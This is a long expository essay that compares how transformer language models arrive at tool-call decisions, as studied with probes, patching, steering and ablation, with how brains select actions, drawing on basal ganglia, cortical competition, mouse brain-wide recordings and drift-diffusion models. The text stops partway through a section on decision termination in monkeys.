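# Where a neural network makes its decisions, and whether AI models have intentions

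## What would count as a decision point or an intention in a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple units, most of them working in parallel. Large language models are neural networks, and some of the text they produce now triggers actions, such as a web search, a database query or an email. A brain also turns the parallel activity of many cells into one action at a time. One can ask whether either system has a decision point, meaning a place, a moment or an internal variable at which the system settles on one option, and whether a system that works this way can have intentions.

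A small experiment shows why this question has no quick answer. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, pairs of coding requests that differed in a single word. The model could call a tool, a piece of outside software that it runs by writing an instruction in a fixed format. It opened its reply with the special marker that starts a tool call when the user's request began with a verb such as "write", and with ordinary text when the request began with one such as "discuss". Gong and colleagues kept only pairs that produced this difference, 500 in all. They ran the model without a chain of thought (the reasoning text that many models write before an answer), so the first item of output showed whether the model had chosen to call the tool.

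One could locate that choice in several places. One is the verb, since nothing else differed. Another is the instructions above the request. With a neutral wording, the model gave a tool call an average probability of 0.85, but without the template that shows how to format a call, the probability fell below one in a million. A third is inside the network, where changing the activity at one spot in layer 24 could restore the call. A fourth is the software that runs the network, which still had to pick an item of output from the probabilities. These answers are compatible because they address different questions, and telling the questions apart takes some knowledge of how the model produces text.

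### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B) then updates the vector at each token position, one layer after another. This running vector is called the residual stream.

Each layer does two things. Its attention heads, which work side by side, bring information from earlier token positions into the present one. Its feed-forward block, or MLP, then computes something new from the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out, the residual stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have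 added:

x = e + (outputs of attention heads) + (outputs of MLPs)

Information stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe the stream as a shared memory that every layer can read and add to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and during it information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text.

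Each pass through the network ends with probabilities for the next token. Separate code draws one token from them, appends it to the text and starts the next pass with that token as input. The first pass processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses this pass to examine the model's internal state before it has written anything. Later passes use both the cache and the new token, but the last layer's output reaches the next pass only through the drawn token.

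### Four meanings of "decision point"

A decision point can be a place, such as a layer, a component or a token position. For instance, *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) looks for the layer at which the ranking of multiple-choice answers settles. In the tool-call experiment, the location of the choice depended on the layer. In lower layers, the effect of changing the verb was at the verb's position. By layer 24, it had moved to the last position of the prompt, where the model computes its first output token.

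A decision point can also be a moment. Within one forward pass, that moment is a place in the order of the layers, and over a whole reply it is a place in the order of the tokens. Until the software samples the token that marks a tool call, the model can still either call a tool or answer without one. Afterwards, every pass has the marker in its input, and the model normally goes on to name a tool. This is commitment, the state in which further evidence or processing normally no longer changes the choice. How firmly a written token commits a model varies. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to state, yes or no, whether a problem called for a tool before solving it. Qwen3-8B acted against its stated answer on 2% of arithmetic problems, and the smaller Qwen3-4B did so on 36% of factual questions.

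Other researchers mean a variable, a quantity whose value carries the choice, wherever in the network its parts are. For 300 of their pairs, Gong and colleagues took the layer-24 state under the "write" type of request, subtracted the state under the "discuss" type, and averaged the differences to get a single vector. How far a state lies along this vector measures call against no call. Many components contribute to this measure. Between layers 20 and 23, where most of the difference builds up, MLPs supplied about 78% of it and attention heads the rest.

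In the strictest sense, a decision point is a bottleneck, something without which the choice can't be made. Some bottlenecks are trivial, such as the whole prompt or the vector at the last position after the last layer. That vector fixes all the probabilities, so swapping it for the one from another prompt always swaps the choice too. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, when they studied which tool a model picks. In the first layer of Qwen 3 4B, they replaced the output of one block at every token of the user's request with the output from a different request, and this restored 0.99 of the score gap between the two tools. They note that this replacement nearly swaps one request for the other, so it can't show where the choice is made. A bottleneck is worth finding only if it lies between the prompt and the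 final vector and is much narrower than the full state of the network.

Decisions, goal representations and intentions are different things. A network makes a decision when it settles on one option, here calling the tool or answering in text. A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome, such as a working function saved to disk, and steers behaviour towards it. An intention settles what an agent will do and guides its later conduct until the agent has done it or given it up. A network could make the decision without having either of the others. A forward pass that favours the call marker looks the same from outside whether or not anything in the network represents the finished function, or would lead the model to try again after a failed call. Philosophers disagree about what more an intention requires, so finding a decision point would not by itself show that the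 network has an intention.

### What the methods can establish

Researchers use four main methods to look for decision points. The methods support claims of different strength: that activity at a site encodes the choice, that changing this activity influences the choice, or that the choice depends on this activity.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows only that the network encodes the variable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and revealed much of what networks encode, but they warn that care is needed in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. In one of the tool-call studies, Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model was about to call a tool.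 In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the probes reached a respectable score on arithmetic problems at 98.75% of the combinations of layer and token position tested. If encoding were enough to make a decision point, nearly every one of those combinations would count as one.

A probe may also pick up something other than the choice. Wu and colleagues found that a separate text-encoding model that saw only the user's request could identify the right tool about as well as a readout of the language model's internal state. The readout might therefore reflect what the request was about rather than what the model was going to do. To separate the two, they shuffled the list of available tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer while the request stayed the same. In those cases, the last-layer readout of Google's Gemma 3 4B matched the answer the model gave under that ordering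 172 times and the answer it gave under the other ordering 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B the count was 76 each, no better than guessing, so a good probe score is weaker evidence that the readout tracks the model's choice in Qwen than in Gemma.

A network can also contain information that it does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image-processing transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that showed the objects, but replacing the activity there did not change the output. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at those positions flipped the output, even though probes recovered little about the count. Relying on probes alone would therefore have led to the wrong layer.

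Activation patching replaces activity in one run with activity from another and checks whether the output changes to match. It can show that the activity influences the output. Gong and colleagues ran the model on a "discuss" request, replaced its layer-24 state at the last prompt position with the state from the matching "write" request, and let the remaining layers run. The call marker became the top prediction in all 200 held-out test pairs. This is strong evidence that the state at that position is enough to change the choice in these prompts. But patching copies the entire vector, including anything else that differs between the two runs, so it provides little evidence about which aspect of the state caused the change.

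Steering is more specific. The researcher adds one chosen direction to the network's internal activity and observes how behaviour changes. Adding the tool-call vector to "discuss" requests produced a tool call every time. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), increasing the strength of one direction raised the rate of tool calls from near 0% to near 100% in five models. Cheng and colleagues used steering to reverse tool decisions that did not fit the model's own abilities, succeeding in 66% to 100% of cases depending on the model and task.

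These are also claims of influence, and both the depth and the strength of the intervention complicate them. Near the output, steering can work simply by raising the score of a particular token. Any intervention could do that, and it doesn't show how the model chooses. Wu and colleagues compared their steering direction with one that only raised the token's score. At the last layer, the score-raising direction did at least as well. In the middle layers of three models, the steering direction switched more calls, which suggests that it acts on the choice itself and not just on its expression. Strength matters because a researcher can push a variable further than it ever moves on its own. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates*, holding the variable at chosen values influenced the decision but gave a narrower range of control than adding the direction. A fair test pushes the variable only as far as the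 model itself does, and compares the effect with that of a random direction of the same length.

Ablation removes or silences a component to find out what the network loses without it. Of the four methods, it comes closest to showing that the network depends on a component, though other components may compensate for the missing one. It can also help distinguish what a model uses from what a probe merely detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the experimenters split a model's activity into many features and ranked them by their weight in a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list.

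Dependence is harder to establish than it looks, as the tool-call vector shows. Gong and colleagues describe the vector as causally necessary because subtracting it from "write" requests abolished the calls. But the subtraction moves the network's state to about where it would lie, on average, after a "discuss" request. This steers the model in the opposite direction, so it is clearer evidence that the vector can influence calls both ways than that calls cannot happen without it. In long simulated customer-service tasks with 16 to 43 tools on offer, subtracting the same vector stopped 36.7% of the calls, compared with 1.5% for random vectors of the same length. The vector therefore influences calls in these tasks too, but most calls still occurred after it was subtracted.

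### A choice made by adding

Because the residual stream is a sum, a transformer can reach a choice to which many components contribute and which none of them controls. A toy example with five components makes this concrete. Suppose they add +0.9, +0.7, −0.4, +0.6 and −0.3 to the score of option A over option B. The total is 1.5. With only two options, softmax reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

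so A is the likelier output, at odds of about 4.5 to 1. Removing components one at a time gives the following.

| Removed | Remaining total | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| +0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| +0.7 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| −0.4 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| +0.6 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| −0.3 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| +0.9 and +0.7 | −0.1 | 0.48 |

A stays ahead when any single component is removed. Removing the first two together puts B slightly ahead, and no other pair does so (removing +0.9 and +0.6 produces an exact tie). An experimenter who ablated one component at a time would correctly conclude that no single component determines the choice. The choice can still be found in the total. A probe on the total predicts the leading option without error. Patching in a total from a run in which B leads makes B lead here, and so does steering the total down by 2. The total is a decision variable in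 the full sense. It is also a bottleneck, but only because the toy model has no other route to the output.

Real networks add up their choices in much the same way. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a list of sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and had it label a new sentence. The gap between the two labels' scores equals the sum of every component's contribution, divided by a common scale. The measured contributions matched the model's actual gap to within 0.05 nats on average (the toy total is 1.5 nats). No attention head directly contributed more than 0.2, and removing any single head reduced the gap of 1.3 by at most 0.14. Removing twenty heads that look up the matching labels together reduced the gap by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Some two dozen other heads push against the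 most recently seen label, like the negative terms in the toy, and removing them increased the gap by 1.39.

The toy model is misleading in one respect, because its components act independently, whereas the later layers of a transformer work on what the earlier ones have added. A transformer component, such as one of the twenty lookup heads, can therefore matter a great deal while contributing little to the score directly. Most of the direct contribution comes from heads in the last six layers, which partly pass on what the lookup heads have gathered. But when Gao and Gao patched in the lookup heads' outputs from a prompt that called for the other label, those outputs alone accounted for about 60% of the change in the gap. Which heads produced the answer therefore depends on whether one credits the heads that last changed the score or the heads that supplied the information.

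A compact variable can likewise depend on a large part of the network. One vector could change the tool-call choice that Gong and colleagues studied, but producing the choice took most of the network. They tried to replay the choice with only some of the network's internal connections active. With 2,000 connections, a core of 18 components was already in place, but the replay recovered essentially none of the effect. Recovering about 81% took 100,000 connections among 1,075 components.

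The last step, sampling a token, happens outside the network. In the toy example, ordinary sampling draws B about 18% of the time, even though A is ahead. Two runs with the same prompt and identical internal activity can therefore end in different actions, and no probe or patch could find the cause, because the runs do not differ until the draw. The odds also depend on the software's settings, such as the temperature, which divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, B comes up about 5% of the time, and if the software always takes the top-scoring token, B never comes up. In a real model, Qwen3-8B, the average probability of a tool call for neutral requests is 0.85, so about 15 draws in 100 would begin with something else.

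Most of the experiments above avoid this randomness by considering only the most likely token, so they can miss changes in how often other tokens are sampled. Removing the +0.9 component from the toy example doesn't change which token is most likely, but under ordinary sampling it would nearly double how often B comes out, from 18% to 35%.

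## Does the brain have one place where actions are selected?

A language model relies on outside software to choose a single token from its probabilities, but a brain has to select an action without outside help. When a thirsty animal at a pool hears a predator, the neurons (nerve cells) that favour drinking and those that favour fleeing are active together, but the animal can't do both. Some neuroscientists think a single structure selects the action, while others think the choice emerges from competition across many regions.

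### The serial picture

On the older view, the brain works in stages. Perceptual areas establish what is in the world, a central cognitive system decides what to do about it, and the motor system carries out the decision. Decisions would then be made in one place, somewhere between the senses and the muscles. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, trace this view to mid-twentieth-century theories of abstract problem solving, such as playing chess, where a person thinks a great deal before each move. Its inventors did not intend it as a theory of all behaviour, but it came to influence nearly every branch of brain research.

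Recordings from monkeys do not fit the picture, which implies that motor areas receive a finished decision and prepare a single movement. The frontal eye fields, an area of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), help control eye movements. During visual search, neurons there respond at first to every conspicuous object, including distractors, and later only to the object the monkey has selected. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps plan arm movements, first reflect where a stimulus is and later the direction in which the monkey has to reach, which may be away from the stimulus.

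Decision signals can also appear in motor areas before they appear in the areas that are supposed to send them. In one experiment that Cisek and Kalaska review, monkeys held or released a lever according to a rule about whether the images they saw matched. Signals of both the rule and the choice were stronger and earlier in the premotor cortex than in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where they should appear first if the serial picture is right.

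These recordings are evidence against a serial process in which motor areas wait for a finished decision. They are weaker evidence against a central decision-maker, because it could send unfinished decisions to motor areas, which would then show several options at first and one later. The decision-maker could also be outside the cortex.

### The basal ganglia as a central selector

The most developed proposal for a central selector places it in the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain. All living vertebrates have them, including the lamprey, whose line split from that of other vertebrates about 560 million years ago. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) starts from a design problem common to animals and robots. When several systems compete for the same limbs or wheels, something has to give one of them access and keep the others out. A system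 with a slight lead should win quickly and completely, and the losers should not distort its movements. The winner also needs some persistence, or an animal about equally hungry and thirsty would take a bite, become slightly less hungry than thirsty, turn to the water, take a sip and turn back.

One way to select an action is for each competing system to suppress all the others. With n systems, this takes n(n − 1) connections. Connecting each system to a central selector and back takes 2n. Both designs need six connections for three systems, but for a hundred systems the first needs 9,900 and the second needs 200. Adding a system to the fully connected network takes another 2n connections, while adding one to the central selector takes two. Redgrave and colleagues argue that evolution should normally favour the design with fewer connections, which also allows one part to change without upsetting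 the rest. This argument is based on the number of connections, and it assumes that every system would otherwise need a direct link to every other.

They then argue that the anatomy of the basal ganglia suits the job. In their model, selection works as follows.

1. Systems throughout the brain that can start an action send commands to the motor regions. Many of the fibres branch, and the branches carry copies of the commands to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia.

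2. The output structures of the basal ganglia, such as the substantia nigra pars reticulata, fire all the time. Their signals inhibit targets in the thalamus (a relay to the cortex) and the brainstem. This is tonic inhibition, and by default it blocks every command.

3. Inside the basal ganglia, the copies compete. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the overall level of activity in a command signal expresses how urgent the action is, which would allow very different actions to compete on one scale.

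4. Striatal neurons in the winning channel inhibit the output neurons of that channel. Those output neurons fall quiet, and the motor regions that they were suppressing can now respond to the command.

5. The output neurons of the losing channels keep firing, or fire more, because another input structure, the subthalamic nucleus, excites them. The other commands remain blocked.

In this model, another system sends the movement command, and the basal ganglia then only release it, by ceasing to inhibit the command's target.

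Drug experiments support the idea of a gate. When researchers removed the inhibition from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head, rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and, if possible, biting it. They also did not get used to repeated touches. When inhibition is not lifted in any channel, an animal hardly moves unless a very strong stimulus provokes it. These results show that basal ganglia output influences which actions get through. They provide less evidence about where the competing actions are weighed against each other, because a gate controlled by other regions would fail in the same two ways. Redgrave and colleagues also left open how the internal circuitry picks the winner.

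They thought that some selection probably goes on throughout the brain and that the basal ganglia handle conflicts between distant systems, a more limited role than the phrase "central selector" suggests. They also described selection at several levels, from a general course of action, such as finding food, down to the pattern of muscle activity that carries it out. So even on their account, an action may depend on several choices in different places.

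### Which action, or how soon?

A gate could also control when an animal acts and leave the choice of action to other regions. David Thura and Paul Cisek tested this in *The Basal Ganglia Do Not Select Reach Targets but Control the Urgency of Commitment* (2017). They recorded from the globus pallidus, which includes one of the output structures of the basal ganglia, while monkeys chose between two reach targets on evidence that changed during the trial. While the monkeys deliberated, neurons in the premotor and motor cortex tracked which target the evidence favoured, but pallidal neurons did not. Pallidal activity changed as the urgency to choose grew, and it distinguished the targets only once a choice had emerged in the cortex.

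Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019) built a broader theory on such findings in *The Urge to Decide and Act*. They propose that signals from the basal ganglia to the cortex set the urgency of a decision, and that urgency affects how soon an animal commits to an action and how vigorously it then moves. In *The basal ganglia*, Dudman and Krakauer also link these structures to vigour, meaning the speed, size and frequency of movements.

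The pallidal recordings are good evidence that the basal ganglia are not the selector in this task, since a selector should reflect the choice at least as early as the regions it controls. But choosing between two practised reaches differs from choosing between eating and running away, and the 1999 proposal was mainly about the second kind of conflict. Urgency can also affect which option is chosen. If the evidence favours the left target early in a trial and the right target later, a signal that forces an early choice will usually produce a reach to the left, even though the signal carries no information about left or right.

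### Competition without a selector

The main alternative to a central selector is Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as pulling a handle. On this hypothesis, the regions that guide movement, mainly in the premotor and parietal cortex, start to prepare several of the available actions at once. The groups of neurons that represent these actions inhibit one another, while other regions add support to particular actions. The prefrontal cortex may favour the action that fits a rule, and the basal ganglia may favour the one that is expected to bring more reward.

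A toy model shows how mutual inhibition can produce a choice. Suppose two groups of neurons, A and B, start out silent and receive inputs of 1.0 and 0.9. The activity of each moves steadily towards its own input minus twice the other's activity, and it cannot fall below zero:

A moves towards 1.0 − 2B

B moves towards 0.9 − 2A

At first, both A and B become more active. A is slightly more active, so it suppresses B more than B suppresses A, and its lead grows from a tenth until A reaches 1.0 and B's activity falls to zero. If another region had added 0.2 to B's input at the start, B would have won. Adding 0.2 after A has won makes no difference, because B's input of 1.1 is still smaller than the 2.0 that A's activity subtracts from it. This circuit has the decisiveness and persistence that Redgrave and colleagues wanted from a selector, and no part of it stands outside the competition.

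Mysore and Kothari (2020), in *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, call models of this type winner-take-all. They report that these models account for recordings from many kinds of task. They say the same of models in which evidence for each option builds up to a threshold, and consider the two types largely equivalent. They also point out that neuroscientists know little about how real circuits carry out either.

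In Cisek's hypothesis, many such competitions take place in regions connected in both directions. Rounis and Humphreys (2015), in *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”*, explain that a choice that begins to emerge in one region spreads to the others and tips their competitions the same way, until they reach what Cisek calls a "distributed consensus". If the choice depends on something visible, such as which of two cups is nearer, it may appear first in the parietal cortex and then influence frontal areas. If it depends on an abstract rule, such as taking only the cup with your name on it, it may begin in frontal areas and spread back. Piekarski (2017), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, restates the hypothesis by saying that the decision depends on whichever area first commits to an action and so influences the rest. Decisions would then start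 in different places on different occasions.

Several findings suggest that people prepare more than one action at a time. *A Biologically Plausible Computational Theory for Value Integration and Action Selection* (Christopoulos, Bonaiuto and Andersen, 2015) models experiments in which participants had to start reaching before they knew which of two targets was the real one. They aimed between the two and corrected course in mid-reach. Two competing plans could produce this path, but so could a single plan to head for the middle, which would keep either correction short. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, participants took longer to start a reach when they had to choose between two targets than when they had only one, but they were better at stopping it. Competition between plans would explain both results if it weakened each plan, since a weaker plan takes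 longer to trigger a movement and is easier to cancel.

Direct recordings from the human brain are rarer. *How action selection can be embodied* (Caruana, Uithol and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from six people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The participants pressed a left or right button to match a central arrow, and were about 50 to 60 milliseconds slower when the arrows beside it pointed the other way. At seven of 46 premotor recording sites, activity was also higher on those trials, as expected if the two responses were competing. But all seven sites were on one electrode in one patient, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

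Brain damage can also disturb the competition. Rounis and Humphreys describe a patient who had to pick up a cup with the hand on the same side as the cup. When the cup was on the left with its handle pointing right, she tended to grasp it with her right hand. She did this less often when the cup was upside down, although the handle was in the same position, and she did not make the error when she only had to point. The sight of a familiar, usable cup seems to have triggered a grasp that she could not suppress. This fits the hypothesis well, but it would also fit a central selector that had become too sensitive to what she saw.

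The flexibility of "distributed consensus" is appealing, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to test. If any region can lead, hardly any order of signals would contradict it unless its supporters predict which kinds of choice should start in which region. The lever experiment shows that such predictions can be difficult. The monkeys were following a rule, yet the signals appeared earlier in the premotor cortex than in the prefrontal cortex, which Piekarski gives as the source of rule-based input.

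### Choosing a good and choosing an action

In these accounts, actions compete with each other. But a person who picks an apple over a pear seems to choose the fruit first and then how to reach for it. According to goods-based theories, the brain assigns each option a value, compares the values without regard to the movements involved, and starts planning an action only after it has chosen. Action-based theories hold that the options compete as partly prepared movements, with value as one influence among several.

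Christopoulos and colleagues give the example of a predator chasing several animals. The predator has to keep reassessing which one to pursue as it runs, because some escape, others come within reach, and the effort needed to catch each one keeps changing. The best target therefore depends on what the predator is already doing. Choosing between renting and buying a house doesn't depend on the chooser's current movements, so a goods-based account is more plausible there.

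Chen and Stuphorn (2015), in *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex*, separated the choice of a gamble from the choice of an eye movement. Two macaque monkeys chose between gambles by looking at one of two targets, whose colours showed the possible amounts of water and their probabilities. The gambles' positions varied between trials, so choosing the same gamble could require eye movements in different directions. The researchers recorded from the supplementary eye field, a frontal area that receives information about value and sends signals to areas that control the eyes. They concentrated on 128 neurons whose activity depended on the direction of the eye movement.

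The activity of these neurons began to predict the chosen gamble about 160 milliseconds before the eyes moved, and the direction of the movement only about 60 milliseconds before. A separate analysis of how much information the neurons carried gave 113 and 47 milliseconds. As the neurons came to reflect the chosen direction more strongly, they reflected the rejected direction less, which is a sign of competition. They also came to reflect the chosen gamble more strongly, but without a matching fall for the rejected one. Chen and Stuphorn conclude that the choice of gamble is probably made elsewhere and then reaches this area, while the choice of eye movement may be made at least partly within it.

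They propose that the choice of good and the choice of action begin independently, and that the choice of good finishes first and then determines which action wins. Part of this fits Cisek's hypothesis, since the neurons for both possible eye movements became active at the start of each choice and the two groups diverged only about 70 milliseconds before the movement. But in a distributed consensus, the two choices should influence each other and develop side by side, and here the choice of good came first.

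Two features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. First, the sequence was clear when the researchers lined up the trials by the start of the eye movement, but when they lined them up by the appearance of the targets, the two signals emerged late and almost together. Chen and Stuphorn reasonably consider the first method more accurate, because the monkeys took varying amounts of time to decide. Second, the task gave the monkeys little reason to let the action affect the choice, because every target was the same distance away, unlike the targets a hunting animal faces.

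### A map of the whole mouse brain

Most of these studies recorded from a few regions picked in advance, so they could easily have missed a selector somewhere else. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration among neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, addressed this problem by recording across the brain during a single task. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Angelaki, Benson and colleagues (2025) report the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. They inserted 699 probes, thin electrodes with many recording sites, into 279 areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, sources of electrical activity that may combine several neurons. Of these, 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons.

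In each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a short wait. The pattern varied from clear to invisible, and for long stretches it appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse that saw nothing could still beat chance by favouring the more likely side. The mice chose correctly on about 81% of all trials and about 59% of those with no visible pattern.

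The main analysis covered 201 regions with enough well-isolated neurons. Angelaki and colleagues trained classifiers (called probes in language model research) to predict each variable from a region's activity. They also tested single neurons while holding the other variables constant, and compared the average activity of whole populations of neurons after pooling data across mice. The table shows in how many of the 201 regions they found a signal with each method.

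| Variable | Classifier | Single neurons | Pooled populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the stimulus | 40 | 19 | 104 |
| Choice of left or right | 172 | 120 | 115 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 | 200 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 | not tested | not tested |

The classifiers could read the choice from more than four times as many regions as the stimulus. They used activity from the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved for the choice, and from the 100 milliseconds after the pattern appeared for the stimulus. About 4% of individual neurons responded to the choice and 0.5% to the side of the stimulus. However, the pooled analysis, which is better at detecting weak signals, found the two signals in almost the same number of regions. It also showed that the stimulus signal built up in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 to 120 milliseconds, which was after the period the classifiers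 covered. The stimulus signal was therefore in fewer regions at first, but it may have spread beyond the 40 where the classifiers found it.

Choice signals were strongest outside the cortex. The classifiers decoded the choice especially well from several hindbrain regions, including the gigantocellular reticular nucleus in the brainstem, and also did well in parts of the thalamus, midbrain, hypothalamus and cerebellum. They could also decode it from motor, prefrontal, touch and visual areas of the cortex, though the signals in many cortical areas were relatively weak. One of the strongest midbrain signals was in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, the output structure that releases commands in the model of Redgrave and colleagues. A central selector in the basal ganglia should produce a signal there, but the same signal appeared in so many other places that it is little evidence that the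 structure has a special role.

Angelaki and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. This is true of activity, but it doesn't show that all these regions take part in choosing. If one small nucleus made every choice and then sent the result to 171 other regions, a classifier could read the choice from all 172, just as in the mice.

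Brains do send out signals of this kind. When a motor region issues a command, other regions often receive a copy, called a corollary discharge, which helps them allow for the effects of the movement. The striatum receives similar copies in the 1999 model. Angelaki and colleagues accept that corollary discharge may account for some of the choice signals they found. Other signals may reflect preparation for the movement after the mouse has chosen. The researchers analysed only the time before the wheel moved, which excluded sensations caused by its turning but could not separate choosing from getting ready to turn it. In most regions, the activity of more than half the neurons also varied with movement of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue.

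Part of the spread may come from the method. The classifiers did not control for the stimulus or for which side was more likely, and both tend to correlate with the choice. The analysis of single neurons did control for them, and it found choice signals in 120 regions, compared with 172 for the classifiers. Some of this drop is probably because the single-neuron analysis can miss a weak signal that many neurons share.

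Timing might distinguish the source of a choice signal from its copies, since a copy cannot come first. Some of the earliest choice signals arose almost together in a part of the thalamus and several areas of the cortex, and the signals in the brainstem came somewhat later. But Angelaki and colleagues timed each region by when the difference between left and right reached 70% of its own maximum, so a signal that started early and grew slowly would look late. The order gives reason to doubt that the choice begins in the brainstem regions with the strongest signals, but it does not identify a source. A strong signal also does not show that the animal needs the region. Earlier experimenters silenced areas with clear decision signals and sometimes saw little change in behaviour.

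## How does a brain pass from weighing options to commitment?

Signals about a choice appear across much of the mouse brain, but to make a decision, the animal has to stop weighing the options at some point and settle on one. Neuroscientists have a simple mathematical model of this step, and they can now record from enough neurons at once to follow a single decision instead of averaging over hundreds.

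### Weighing evidence up to a threshold

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two options, such as left and right. A single quantity, z, is the balance of the evidence so far. It starts at zero, rises when the evidence favours right and falls when it favours left. In each short stretch of time dt, it changes by

dz = μ dt + σ dW

The first term is the drift, and μ is the average strength of the evidence for right. The second is noise, where dW is a random step that averages zero and σ sets the size of the steps. The weighing stops when z reaches a threshold, either +B, which produces the choice "right", or −B, which produces "left". Huk and Meister (2012) explain in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* that the model comes from an analogy with a particle that drifts and jitters between two absorbing walls.

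The noise sometimes carries z to the wrong threshold. If right is the correct answer, so that μ is positive, then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μB/σ²))

mean decision time = (B/μ) tanh(μB/σ²)

The second formula follows from the first. On average, z ends at B times the difference between the share of correct choices and the share of errors. Since z moves at an average speed of μ, the mean time is this distance divided by μ.

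If μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and B = 1, accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The average end point is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so at a speed of 0.5 the mean time is 0.92 units. Raising the threshold by 32%, to 1.32, increases accuracy by six percentage points, to 79%, and the mean time by 65%, to 1.53.

Psychologists also call the threshold "caution", and the best level of caution depends on the situation. In *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014) rate a threshold by the number of correct choices it produces per unit of time, including the time spent reacting and waiting for the next trial. If this extra time is 1 unit per trial, the lower threshold in the example produces 0.38 correct choices per unit and the higher one 0.31. If it is 10 units, the higher threshold is slightly better, at 0.068 against 0.067. When the evidence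 is pure noise, the best threshold is zero, because waiting can't improve on a guess. People seem to control the threshold, though not separately for every stimulus. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, participants who judged moving dots appeared to apply the same criterion to strong and weak motion.

In the model, commitment happens at the exact moment z reaches the threshold B, and later evidence has no effect. The model treats weighing and stopping as separate operations. In the winner-take-all circuit described earlier, the competition ends by itself when one group of neurons has silenced the other, but a brain that works like the drift-diffusion model needs something to compare z with B. That comparison could happen in a different part of the brain from the one that represents z.

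### Drift in the cortex, bursts in the midbrain

Much of the evidence comes from a task in which a monkey watches a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right while the rest appear at random, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Huk and Meister review what neurons do during this task. In a visual area called MT, they fire at a fairly steady rate that depends on the strength of the motion. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, neurons that favour one target gradually fire faster before the monkey looks at it. Their firing rate climbs more steeply when the motion is stronger, but it reaches about the same level just before the eyes move. We would expect this if LIP activity represented z and something ended the decision when z was high enough. Huk and Meister warn, however, that we can't infer the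 computation that produces a signal from the signal's resemblance to z.

The superior colliculus in the midbrain receives signals from LIP and is a natural candidate for the area that applies the threshold. But its average activity during the task looks much like LIP's, which for years suggested that the two areas had the same function. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, recorded from both areas at once in two monkeys. They compared neurons that favoured the same target, and averaged activity across groups of neurons on single trials instead of across many trials.

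On single trials, the resemblance disappeared. LIP activity wandered up and down as it drifted, as z does in the model, while activity in the colliculus came in bursts, with a large one starting about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement. On about half the trials, Stine and colleagues added a weak pulse of motion lasting a tenth of a second. The pulse changed LIP activity for several hundred milliseconds, as it should if LIP adds up evidence, but its effect in the colliculus soon faded.

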